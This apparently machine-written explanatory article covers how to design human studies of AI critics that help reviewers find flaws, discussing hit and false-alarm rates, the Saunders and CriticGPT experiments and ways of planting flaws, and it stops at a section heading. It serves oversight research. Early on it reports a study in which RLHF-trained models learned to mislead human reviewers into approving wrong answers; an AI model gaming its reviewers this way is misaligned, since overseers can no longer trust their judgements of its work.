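# Designing human studies of AI-assisted error detection

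## What these studies measure

Human studies of AI-assisted error detection test whether people judge a piece of work better after an AI system has commented on it. In the basic setup, one AI system produces an output, such as a summary or a short program, that may contain a flaw. A person has to decide whether it does, and a second AI system gives them one written comment alleging a mistake. A correct comment may help the person catch something they would have missed, but they may also believe an incorrect one.

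A reviewer is the person who looks for flaws in a piece of work. Papers also call this person a rater, labeler, contractor, judge or evaluator. A critique is a written comment that points out an alleged flaw, and the critic is the AI system that writes critiques. Reviewers in the assisted condition see critiques along with the work, while those in the unassisted condition see only the work. This research is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that help people supervise AI outputs they could not reliably judge unaided.

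AI developers care whether people notice errors because they train their models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. An error lowers an output's rating only if people notice it, and an overlooked error can raise the rating if it makes the output look more complete. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives this danger as the reason for building critics.

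Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed the effect in small models of that period. They trained models to answer questions about long passages, using predicted human approval as the reward. They also trained models to write programs, using a stand-in for the simple tests that their reviewers tended to run as the reward. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers approved 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after.

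Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists model-written critiques as one way to assist human raters, but cautions that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might defer to the assistant every time.

### The parts of a study

Every study in the field has five parts: a set of items to review, a ground truth (the researchers' record of which flaws each item really contains), reviewers, conditions to compare, and an outcome measure. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which reports an early OpenAI experiment, illustrates all five. The items were summaries of some aspect of a longer text. For some of them, the researchers asked the writers to plant a flaw that would be hard to spot and to record what it was, which supplied the ground truth. The reviewers were paid labelers. Unassisted reviewers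 had to write every critique themselves, while assisted reviewers also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. For the summaries with planted flaws, the outcome measure was whether the reviewer's list of critiques covered the flaw. Unassisted reviewers found it 27% of the time and assisted reviewers 45%. The model was a far weaker critic than those of 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still use the design.

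*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the case of one person and one round of comments. It sets out a preregistered pilot (a small trial whose plan the researchers file in advance) with 50 students as reviewers. Each student first completes and locks an independent review. Some students then receive AI feedback with frozen text, while the others continue unaided for the same amount of time. The researchers want to know whether the feedback helps students detect major issues, and whether it leads them to raise erroneous major concerns or change correct judgements for the worse. Some studies add an AI-alone baseline, which is the AI critic's score on the same items with no human involved.

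Researchers can easily leave out the count of erroneous concerns. Without it, they can hardly interpret the count of detected issues.

### Hits and false alarms

In some studies, reviewers give a yes-or-no answer on whether each item is flawed. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers report as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they report as flawed. When an item can contain several flaws, researchers often replace the hit rate with the share of real flaws that reviewers catch.

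Computer scientists more often use the terms recall and precision. Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, which matters to anyone deciding whether to act on a report. Unlike the two rates above, precision depends on what share of the items are flawed. If nearly all of them are sound, even a careful reviewer's reports will mostly be wrong.

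Hits and false alarms tend to rise together. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code and noticed that the chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in the critique. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the correct one.

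People differ in the same way. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, gave pairs of fingerprints to 44 professional examiners and 44 novices and asked whether both prints came from the same finger. The examiners recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%, but the novices also declared a match on 52% of the pairs that did not match, compared with 12% for the examiners.

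### Telling discrimination from readiness to complain

Signal detection theory, a framework that researchers have used since the mid-twentieth century, separates two things that a hit rate mixes. It assumes that each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed items arouse more on average, but some sound items look fishy and some flawed ones look clean, so the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer reports a flaw whenever suspicion passes a threshold. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

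d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. It measures discrimination, the reviewer's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones, and a value of zero means the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to report flaws and negative when the reviewer reports them readily.

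Studies need to measure both caught flaws and false alarms because AI assistance can increase both. In an invented example with 100 flawed and 100 sound items, unassisted reviewers catch 40 of the flawed items and raise 10 false alarms, while assisted reviewers catch 60 and raise 25.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 flawed items) | 40 | 60 |
| False alarms (of 100 sound items) | 10 | 25 |
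| z(H) | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
| d' | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Precision | 80% | 71% |
| Correct verdicts (of 200) | 130 | 135 |

The assisted reviewers catch 50% more flaws, but their d' is no higher. It is 0.10 lower, a difference well within chance for this few items (the standard error is about 0.28 if the judgements are independent). The difference between the groups is in c. If the unassisted reviewers had kept their own d' and lowered their threshold to 0.21, they would have caught about 62 flaws and raised about 23 false alarms. Telling them to flag flaws more readily might have helped as much as the critic did.

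Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of flawed and sound items. Correct verdicts rise from 130 to 135 with assistance because, when items are evenly split, a threshold near the midpoint gives the most correct answers. If the mix changes to 100 flawed and 900 sound items and the two rates stay the same, accuracy falls with assistance from 85% to 73.5%. The change in mix does not affect the d' values. Robson and colleagues therefore recommend equal numbers of both kinds of item, and they found in simulations that an uneven mix distorted percent correct much more than d'. However, they also cite evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so reviewers may be more alert in a laboratory study where half the items are flawed than they are at work.

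If the researchers had used only the 100 flawed items, they would have seen hits rise from 40 to 60 and reported a 50% improvement. Without sound items for comparison, a study cannot show whether a critic made reviewers better at detecting flaws or only more willing to call an item flawed.

This gap is still common in tests of the critics themselves. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI systems over them. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so the ranking may partly reflect how readily each system reports errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test that included 69 harmless code changes as controls alongside 65 defective ones. Of the 47 defects that reached an AI code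 reviewer, the models detected between 31 and 46. They also rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes, and the three models that detected the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment with people, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had programmers check correct code as well as code with silent or visible defects.

A reviewer's threshold can also shift while the hit rate stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models approve or reject recommendations accompanied by more or less detailed accounts of how another system had reached them. The models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The experiment had no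 human reviewers, but measuring the same two rates would reveal the same shift in people.

The formulas assume bell curves of equal width. Also, z has no finite value when a rate is 0 or 1, so researchers with small samples have to apply a correction, such as adding 0.5 to the hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. A single d' for the assisted condition also averages over good and bad advice. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching for cancers with machine prompts had the highest d' when the prompts were correct, a lower d' when there was no prompt, and the lowest when the prompts were incorrect. A critic that is usually right can therefore raise the average d' while lowering it on the items the critic gets wrong.

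The formulas also need a yes-or-no answer per item. When reviewers write open-ended lists of critiques, there is no fixed number of chances to raise a false alarm, so precision, the share of critiques that are valid, is the more natural check. Saunders and colleagues worried that their assisted reviewers were accepting invalid critiques, so they asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge every critique. These writers considered 73% of critiques valid without assistance and 71% with it, so precision barely changed. But reviewers wrote more critiques with help. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

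### Four outcomes that papers run together

Authors often write that assisted reviewers did better without specifying what they did better at. The outcome might be the flaws that reviewers found, their verdict on the whole item, the quality rating they gave, or someone's preference for one critique over another. Critics can improve any of these without improving the rest.

Researchers count the flaws found by checking whether the reviewer identified a specific problem in the ground truth. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors the description of a known bug and asked how well a critique covered it. They asked separately whether the critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or petty complaints, because a critique can describe a serious bug correctly and also make a false claim.

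A verdict is a coarser measure, recording only whether the reviewer judged the item correct or incorrect. Wen and colleagues used verdicts, and so did *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people judged factuality with various kinds of AI help. Verdicts are easy to score, but if a reviewer rejects a broken program because of a bug that does not exist, the rejection still counts as a hit. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by recording "right-reason" hits, rejections that named the requirement the recommendation actually violated, which made up 98% of the hits. When Wen and colleagues report a rising "false positive rate", they mean that people approved more wrong answers, which in error detection is called a rise in misses.

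Quality ratings show whether critiques change opinions. Saunders and colleagues found that the average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale when reviewers had assistance. The critiques evidently made reviewers harsher, but it is unclear whether 4.9 was more accurate, because nobody had established what rating the summaries deserved. People can also notice an error without changing their rating. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10% (a d' of about 1.1). Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

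Preference is the measure furthest from detection. Another person compares two critiques and picks the better one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) opens with the claim that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The result behind this claim, given further down the announcement, is that a second trainer preferred the assisted person's critique more than 60% of the time. That is evidence about which critique a trainer would rather read. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preference rates and that raters may struggle to check obscure claims, so a trainer may prefer a critique for its style or miss a false claim in it.

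The right outcome to measure depends on how the judgement will be used. A programmer about to fix a bug needs to know where it is. In RLHF, the training signal is a rating or a comparison, so a flaw that a reviewer spots but does not mark down has no effect on the model. McAleese and colleagues had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, because running the whole training process with and without critics was too expensive. They also noted that this assumption might fail because critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

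## Experiments in which reviewers write critiques with and without AI help

OpenAI ran the two experiments that set the pattern for this kind of study. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues had people list the faults in short summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues had programmers review code. In both, reviewers wrote critiques rather than giving verdicts, so someone else had to judge whether each critique was any good. The AI critics were early models, far weaker than those of 2026, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the designs have held up better.

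### Choosing critiques from a menu

Each item in the 2022 experiment started with a passage, such as a short story, a Wikipedia article or a news page, and a question about one aspect of it. Saunders and colleagues chose fairly long passages, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, because they expected help to matter more when there was more to read. Every question had three answers. The researchers' best model wrote one, and a paid labeler wrote the other two, first one in good faith and then one meant to mislead readers. The misleading answer had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a long time to discover.

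Crossing three kinds of answer with two conditions, assisted and unassisted, gives six combinations. The researchers gave each combination to a different reviewer who had not seen the passage before, so nobody could carry over a flaw they had noticed in another version. However, this means that every comparison between an assisted and an unassisted review also compares two people, and only averaging over many questions removes the difference between them.

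Reviewers had no time limit. Their instructions were to write as many different critiques as they could think of, read only as much of the passage as they needed, and take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They rated each critique's severity, from minor to critical, and assigned it a category, such as a missing point or a factual error.

Assisted reviewers also saw a menu of up to eight critiques. The same model that had written the model-generated answers wrote these critiques at eight different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), so the list mixed predictable critiques with more unusual ones. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's own estimate of each critique's helpfulness, which reviewers could see. Reviewers could edit the critiques they copied from the menu into their own lists, but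 edited only 15.3% of them.

With the menu, reviewers found about 50% more critiques, with increases for all three kinds of answer. The share of the model's answers that received at least one critique rose from 54% to 78%. Minor complaints and missing points made up most of the increase, though reviewers also reported more major and critical errors. Reviewers found more critiques even though the critic wrote worse ones than the people it was helping. In a separate test, labelers considered its critiques helpful much less often than human-written ones.

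Assisted reviewers copied most of the critiques they submitted from the menu. They copied about as many as unassisted reviewers wrote from scratch, so by rough arithmetic they wrote only about half as many of their own. Some of that drop must have occurred because reviewers had no reason to write up faults already on the menu. They may also have searched less, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

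AI help did not slow reviewers down much. In an earlier trial, unassisted reviewers took 6.3 minutes and found 0.74 critiques per answer. With four AI critiques to choose from, they took 5.8 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they took 6.3 minutes and found 1.31. Reviewers would be expected to find more critiques when offered more suggestions, whether they were checking the suggestions carefully or just accepting them.

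### Checking whether the extra critiques were real

Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading answers check other people's critiques, to find out whether reviewers were just accepting false suggestions. A simple count of critiques doesn't separate false critiques of good answers from sound critiques of bad ones. But these writers knew for certain of at least one flaw in each of their answers, because they had planted it (usually just one per answer).

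One question in the released data asked about the duties of two Azerbaijani institutions, the Prosecutor's Office and the Ministry of Internal Affairs. To plant a flaw, the writer replaced "the police service" with "the judges" in a sentence about preventing crime. The unassisted reviewer missed the swap but complained twice that the answer left out other duties. The assisted reviewer listed the swap, using a critique from the menu.

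Across all the misleading answers, assistance raised the rate at which reviewers found the planted flaw from 27% to 45%, while the share of valid critiques barely changed (73% against 71%). These results are much better evidence than the 50% increase in the raw count.

However, the paper gives the 27% and the 45% as plus or minus 5 points each, which is one standard error, though many readers will take it for a 95% interval. If the two groups are independent, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. The critic probably did help people find planted flaws, but the estimate of how much it helped is very imprecise. The paper also counts critiques that were both valid and novel, which presumably means faults the researchers had not planted. These rose from 0.18 to 0.24 per answer, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06, a difference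 that chance could easily produce.

The writer who planted each flaw also judged the critiques. The writer was best placed to tell whether a critique covered the planted flaw, but also had to judge critiques of the rest of the answer, including their own unintended mistakes. In the Azerbaijan example, the writer had listed "protecting ordinary citizens" among the duties of the Prosecutor's Office in both the honest and misleading versions. An unassisted reviewer of the honest version objected that the passage contained no such duty. If someone had raised that objection against the misleading version, the writer would have decided whether it was valid.

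The writers may also have been able to tell which critiques came from the model. Saunders and colleagues do not describe hiding the conditions from them, and reviewers copied most menu critiques word for word. More importantly, the check covered only the misleading answers, all of which contained a flaw, so it does not show how many false critiques reviewers accepted on the other answers, some of which may have had no flaws.

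The researchers trained the critic to imitate critiques by the same pool of labelers that supplied the reviewers, and they describe the result as a way to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful". A critic like this mostly reminds a reviewer of what a colleague might have noticed. The researchers thought it unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. If everyone in the pool overlooks a certain kind of error, the reviewer, the critic and the judge will probably all miss it, and the results won't show that they did.

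The task was also fairly easy. Reviewers needed at most about ten minutes per answer, and the researchers warn that their positive result might not carry over to harder work. They showed that a critic can help people find flaws that they could find alone but often miss, but scalable oversight is mainly about flaws that people could not reliably find on their own.

### Planting bugs in working code

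McAleese and colleagues wanted harder and more realistic material, so they took real requests and answers from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT and kept those in which at least half the lines of the answer were Python code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family. They trained it with RLHF on people's ratings of critiques instead of training it to imitate critiques that people had written.

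Most of the training data came from a procedure the researchers call tampering. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written to introduce one or more subtle bugs, then explained each bug as though they had just caught it while reviewing someone else's code. The contractor also ran an AI critic on the altered code three times to check that it missed the bug at least once. This filter by itself lowers that critic's measured hit rate. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Finally, the same contractor compared three critiques from models with a fourth made from their own explanation.

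Tampering solves several problems. Many ordinary answers contain no serious error, so a critic learns little from critiques of them. When there is an error, a person rating critiques may not know about it and may prefer a well-written critique that misses it. Someone who has just planted a bug knows what a good critique has to mention. However, the contractors typically rated their own explanations higher than independent raters did.

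Planting a bug can leave traces, such as a clumsy edit, that give it away. To test for this, the researchers trained other models to classify code as tampered with or untouched. Small models did poorly, which suggests the planted bugs left no obvious traces, although larger models did better.

The researchers held out some of the tampered code for testing and added a second set of programs with natural flaws. These came from the ChatGPT data, where an earlier contractor had given each program a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The natural bugs were less severe and easier to catch, as expected given that a person had already caught each one. This set is therefore unlikely to include many of the bugs that people usually overlook, which are the ones reviewers most need a critic to find.

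### Editing a critic's draft

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They took a median of about 50 minutes per item, so haste is a less likely explanation for what they missed than it would be for reviewers who spent a few minutes with a summary.

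Assisted reviewers started with a critique box that already contained the AI critic's comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code. They could keep, delete, reword or add to these comments. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own.

In one published example, ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would have passed. CriticGPT pointed out this flaw but also overstated how serious some other issues were. In another example, a critique of a short encryption program, McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is false. They do not say which, and a reader who knows no cryptography would have trouble working it out.

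Other contractors then graded the critiques. Each grader saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing which came from a person, a model or a team, and never graded their own. Graders had a description of the known bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on catching that bug, completeness, nitpicks and invented problems, and also gave it an overall score. Graders agreed most on whether a critique had caught the known bug, and clearly less on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks.

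CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than unassisted reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. On these bugs, graders preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. After reading the human critiques, the researchers attributed the difference mainly to their brevity, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs.

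This comparison favored CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on tampered code and had been rewarded for critiques that contractors of this kind would rate highly. Its lead over unassisted reviewers was smaller on natural bugs, where graders preferred its critiques 62.8% of the time. The researchers also noticed that it had learned in training to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

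Assisted reviewers wrote considerably more complete critiques than unassisted ones, but not more complete than the critic's own. The critic invented problems at the highest rate, unassisted reviewers at the lowest, and assisted reviewers in between. These results fit the way reviewers edited the drafts. They deleted comments far more readily than they added them, and deleting a comment can remove an invented problem but cannot make a critique more complete. Assisted reviewers evidently missed some of the critic's false claims, since they still invented more problems than unassisted reviewers. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic had invented.

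Graders preferred the assisted reviewers' critiques to the unassisted ones, but they liked the critic's unedited draft about as much, which affects how to interpret the "60%" in that announcement. On natural bugs, the assisted critiques were preferred 60.4% of the time and the critic's own 62.8% of the time, both against the same unassisted reviewers. The difference between those two rates is well within chance. McAleese and colleagues give 69% intervals, which are again about one standard error either way. A 95% interval for the 60.4% would run from roughly 56% to 65%, so the preference for assisted over unassisted critiques is unlikely to be due to chance.

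There is better evidence that the human contributed something. CriticGPT chose its final critique by searching through 28 candidates for the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of comments.

By changing the length bonus, the researchers could make the critic write longer critiques, which were more complete but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. They plotted this trade-off as a curve, using the natural bugs. The assisted reviewers' critiques lay beyond the curve. They contained fewer spurious claims than the critic alone produced at a similar level of completeness, at any setting tested. The reviewers helped by filtering out spurious claims, though they rarely found anything the critic had missed.

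Reviewers may not remain a good filter for the AI's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks and found that assistance made people correct the AI's errors less often, even when it raised their overall accuracy. They sought complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone, but the methods they tried for combining the two added little on average.

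### The errors in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated as flawless. Most of these answers were outside the critic's speciality because they involved no code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

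The 24% is a share of the answers the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from "flawless" answers without that selection. The comparison therefore mixes two ways the critic may have helped: by picking out the answers that were worth a second look, and by showing the contractor what was wrong with them. It doesn't establish that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding hidden errors.

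Suppose, for example, that unaided second reviewers would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, or 6%, and that the critic flags 250 answers, including those 60. Unaided reviewers who looked only at the flagged answers would then mark down 60 of 250, or 24%. The critic would be valuable because it saves people from reviewing the other 750 answers, but its critiques would not have made anyone a better reviewer.

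To separate the two effects, some reviewers would have to judge flagged answers without seeing the critique. The yield also depends on the share of answers that the critic flagged. If it flagged a quarter, 24% of that quarter is 6% of all answers, the same yield as a second unaided review of everything. If it flagged half, the yield would be 12%.

The two groups of contractors also faced different questions. One group judged whether a specific complaint was serious, while the other had to assess the whole answer without a complaint to start from. People could easily agree with a complaint that they would never have raised or cared about on their own, and the researchers had no independent record of which answers were really faulty. The paper's more modest claim, that critics found hundreds of errors in data rated as flawless, requires only that the contractors were usually right when they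 agreed with the critic, so it does not depend on the 6%.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Since RLHF relies mostly on comparisons between answers, both research groups tested directly whether critiques improve them, and neither got much out of it.

Saunders and colleagues first asked reviewers to compare answers with and without critiques, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the ground truth. Human-written critiques brought a statistically significant improvement, while model-written ones brought a small improvement that could have been noise. The researchers dropped this task, which needed a lot of labelling to show any effect, and switched to having reviewers write critiques, where they thought a benefit would be easiest to measure.

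McAleese and colleagues used problems from programming competitions, where a set of tests determines whether a solution works. They had ChatGPT attempt hard problems repeatedly until they had pairs of solutions, one working and one failing. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Some saw a critique of each solution. The contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, and the critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the setup put the critiques at a disadvantage, because they had used a great deal of computing power to find solutions that were hard to tell apart but made only one attempt to critique each solution.

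This is the only experiment in either paper that scored human reviewers against a ground truth independent of anyone's opinion, so its result should carry some weight. The experiment used an early critic without the search procedure, and a modern one might well do better. Critiques might also help less with comparisons than with lists of faults, because a critic that looks for problems will often report some in both answers, and the reviewer still has to work out which problems are real and which matter more. Reviewers who only list faults can count each reported problem without weighing it against the others.

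### How the two designs differ

| | Saunders and colleagues | McAleese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Summaries of one aspect of a passage | Short programs by ChatGPT |
| What assisted reviewers start with | An empty list and a menu of up to eight critiques | A draft that contains the critic's comments |
| Result if they do nothing | No critiques | The critic's own critique |
| Main measures | Number of critiques; intended flaw found or not | Known bug caught; completeness; invented problems; preference |
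| Who judges the critiques | The writer of the planted flaw | Other contractors, blind to the source |
| AI-alone baseline for critiques | None on the planted flaws | Yes |

Reviewers given a menu of the critic's claims have to add the ones they want, while reviewers given a pre-filled draft have to delete the ones they don't. A lazy reviewer therefore scores badly with the menu and about as well as the critic with the draft, which may also anchor the thinking of a reviewer who is trying hard. If the critic is better than the reviewers, pre-filling will produce a large "benefit of assistance" even if nobody reads the draft. The AI-alone baseline in the CriticGPT study prevents this misreading, but only when it is quoted alongside the comparison with unassisted reviewers.

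Reviewers can pick a critique from a menu without thinking carefully about it, since clicking takes less effort than searching. In one released sample, soldiers had taken away the father of a girl called Yafa, but in the misleading answer they had taken her mother. The assisted reviewer copied the correction from the menu and marked the error as critical, then rated the answer 7 out of 7. The rating may have been a slip, but listing a critique does not prove that the reviewer took it in.

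Counting critiques gives reviewers credit for real faults that nobody planted, which is useful because most work has more than one fault. But a count treats a missing detail and a serious error alike unless the researchers weight them by severity, and a reviewer can raise it by splitting one complaint into two. Scoring whether reviewers find a known flaw avoids both problems, and graders agree more on the scores. However, a reviewer who misses the planted bug but finds a worse one gets no credit. This method can also favour long critiques, which is why the CriticGPT study needed its separate question about invented problems.

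Neither study could measure a strict false-alarm rate. The CriticGPT test sets contained only programs with known bugs, and Saunders and colleagues had no independent way to know which of their honest answers were sound. The grading of invented problems partly makes up for this, but the graders knew that each program had a bug and so deserved some complaints. Neither study tested how assisted reviewers behave when there are no errors to find.

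### Critics since 2024

OpenAI soon moved on from CriticGPT. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that it was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. Their newer reviewer can search a whole code base and run the code, whereas CriticGPT was given only a short program. In their tests, these abilities helped a model catch more critical issues while raising fewer false alarms, so the improvement did not come only from flagging more problems.

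They also tuned it to make fewer comments. They argue that a comment is worth showing only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking it and the damage it does if it is wrong. They accept that the system will miss some bugs as a result, because programmers stop using a tool that often raises false alarms. Reviewers in a new experiment might therefore see fewer and better comments than reviewers did in 2024, and have less practice at rejecting bad ones.

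AI critics have advanced outside programming too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, which provided AI reviews of papers alongside human ones. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also complained that the AI reviews misread equations and tables, were too long, and had trouble telling important issues from trivial ones.

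These figures show how much critics have improved, but they cannot replace a controlled experiment. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but a programmer may do so because the comment is right, because complying is harmless, or because they trust the tool. The study also has no unassisted group to show what the programmers would have caught alone. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could begin to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

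## How researchers know which flaws are there

Both OpenAI experiments scored people against flaws that somebody had planted or already caught. Researchers can also ask experts to annotate existing work, or run a mechanical check, such as a program's test suite. None of these methods gives a complete list of an item's flaws, and the missing flaws can change which condition looks better.

| Method | Main cost | What it misses | Likely bias |
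|---|---|---|---|
| Planting flaws | Writing flaws that are subtle but real | The item's own flaws, and errors that are hard to fake | Against any critic that the researchers used to filter out easy flaws |
| Collecting flaws already caught | Waiting for people to find them | Flaws that nobody noticed or reported | Towards unassisted people |
| Expert annotation | Hours of specialist time | Flaws that experts overlook or disagree about | Towards reviewers who think like the experts |
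| Mechanical checks | Building a thorough check, where the work allows one | Anything the check doesn't cover, and often the flaw's location | Towards reviewers who look for what the check covers |

### Writing flaws that are subtle but real

Planting a flaw is hard because it must matter to reviewers but not be immediately obvious to them. For the test with 100 planted errors, Litvak listed 62 kinds of error found in experimental psychology, but the first batch of planted errors was too easy for AI systems to find. To make the errors harder to find, Litvak deleted text as well as altering it, for instance removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

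Even with the harder errors, at least one system caught 93 of the 100. The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged their absence. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have, but a missing statement is a more debatable flaw than a wrong number, since honest authors leave such statements out too. Litvak also checked only a sample of the planted errors, so a few may not be errors.

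*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how the researchers who provided AI reviews for the AAAI-26 conference automated the planting of flaws. They had an AI model write 783 edits to the source files of 120 published papers, each meant to damage the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance. Software accepted an edit if it matched the right place in the file and the paper still compiled, but these checks don't show that the edit damaged the paper.

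Two people independently inspected 35 of these edits, chosen at random. They agreed that 22 were errors a peer review should catch and that nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. Both accepted six of the seven edits to correctness, but only three of the seven to presentation and three of the seven to significance.

This makes the main result hard to interpret. The review system detected 64% of the edits, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. If only 22 in 35 edits deserved a comment, an ideal reviewer that ignored the trivial ones would have scored about 63%. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 77%. The system is probably better than the single prompt, since both faced the same edits, but we can't infer from the 64% what share of serious errors it catches. A reviewer could also raise its score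 on these papers by flagging trivial edits.

Experts can write better flaws, but it takes a lot of work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems, some correct and some flawed. For one dataset, an AI model drafted deceptive solutions to graduate-level science questions. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, then tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. They changed 165 of the 198 drafts. For 19 questions, the researchers altered the answer choices, most often because the specialists could not otherwise write a convincing wrong argument. For the mathematics dataset, the researchers started with 187 worked solutions and had 95 left after reviewing the corrupted versions by hand. Four of those reached the right answer despite serious errors.

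### Checking planted flaws with people

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed proposals for experiments from published machine-learning papers. They then had an AI model introduce one methodological flaw into each proposal, typically by editing about 2% of the text. An edit might, for example, give the favoured method more tuning than its rival or let it use information from the test data. This produced 1,858 pairs of original and tampered proposals.

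Validators with graduate-level training in machine learning checked 210 pairs of proposals in two stages. They first saw the two proposals in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one without knowing which was the original. The researchers then revealed the intended flaw, and the validators judged whether it was real and consequential.

In the blind stage, validators picked the original in 123 pairs (59%) and the tampered version in 73, and could not decide on 14. After the reveal, they judged 166 of the flaws valid. The sample over-represented pairs that strong AI models had got wrong, so Ebadian and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full set and estimated that 86% of the flaws were valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%). When validators rejected a flaw, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but considered the new version a legitimate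 alternative.

The blind choice is valuable because the validators made it before anyone told them the answer. When they had chosen the original, they later judged 93% of the flaws valid and the rest ambiguous. When they had chosen the tampered version, they still accepted 46 of the 73 flaws (63%). In those 46 cases, the validators may have realised that they had overlooked something, or they may have deferred to the researchers' explanation. To tell which, researchers could include some pairs with a harmless edit and a false explanation of why it is a flaw, and count how often validators accept the explanation.

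Only one validator checked each pair, so the study also can't show how often two qualified people would agree. Experts were scarce, so Ebadian and colleagues chose to cover more pairs rather than check each pair more than once.

### Collecting flaws that someone already caught

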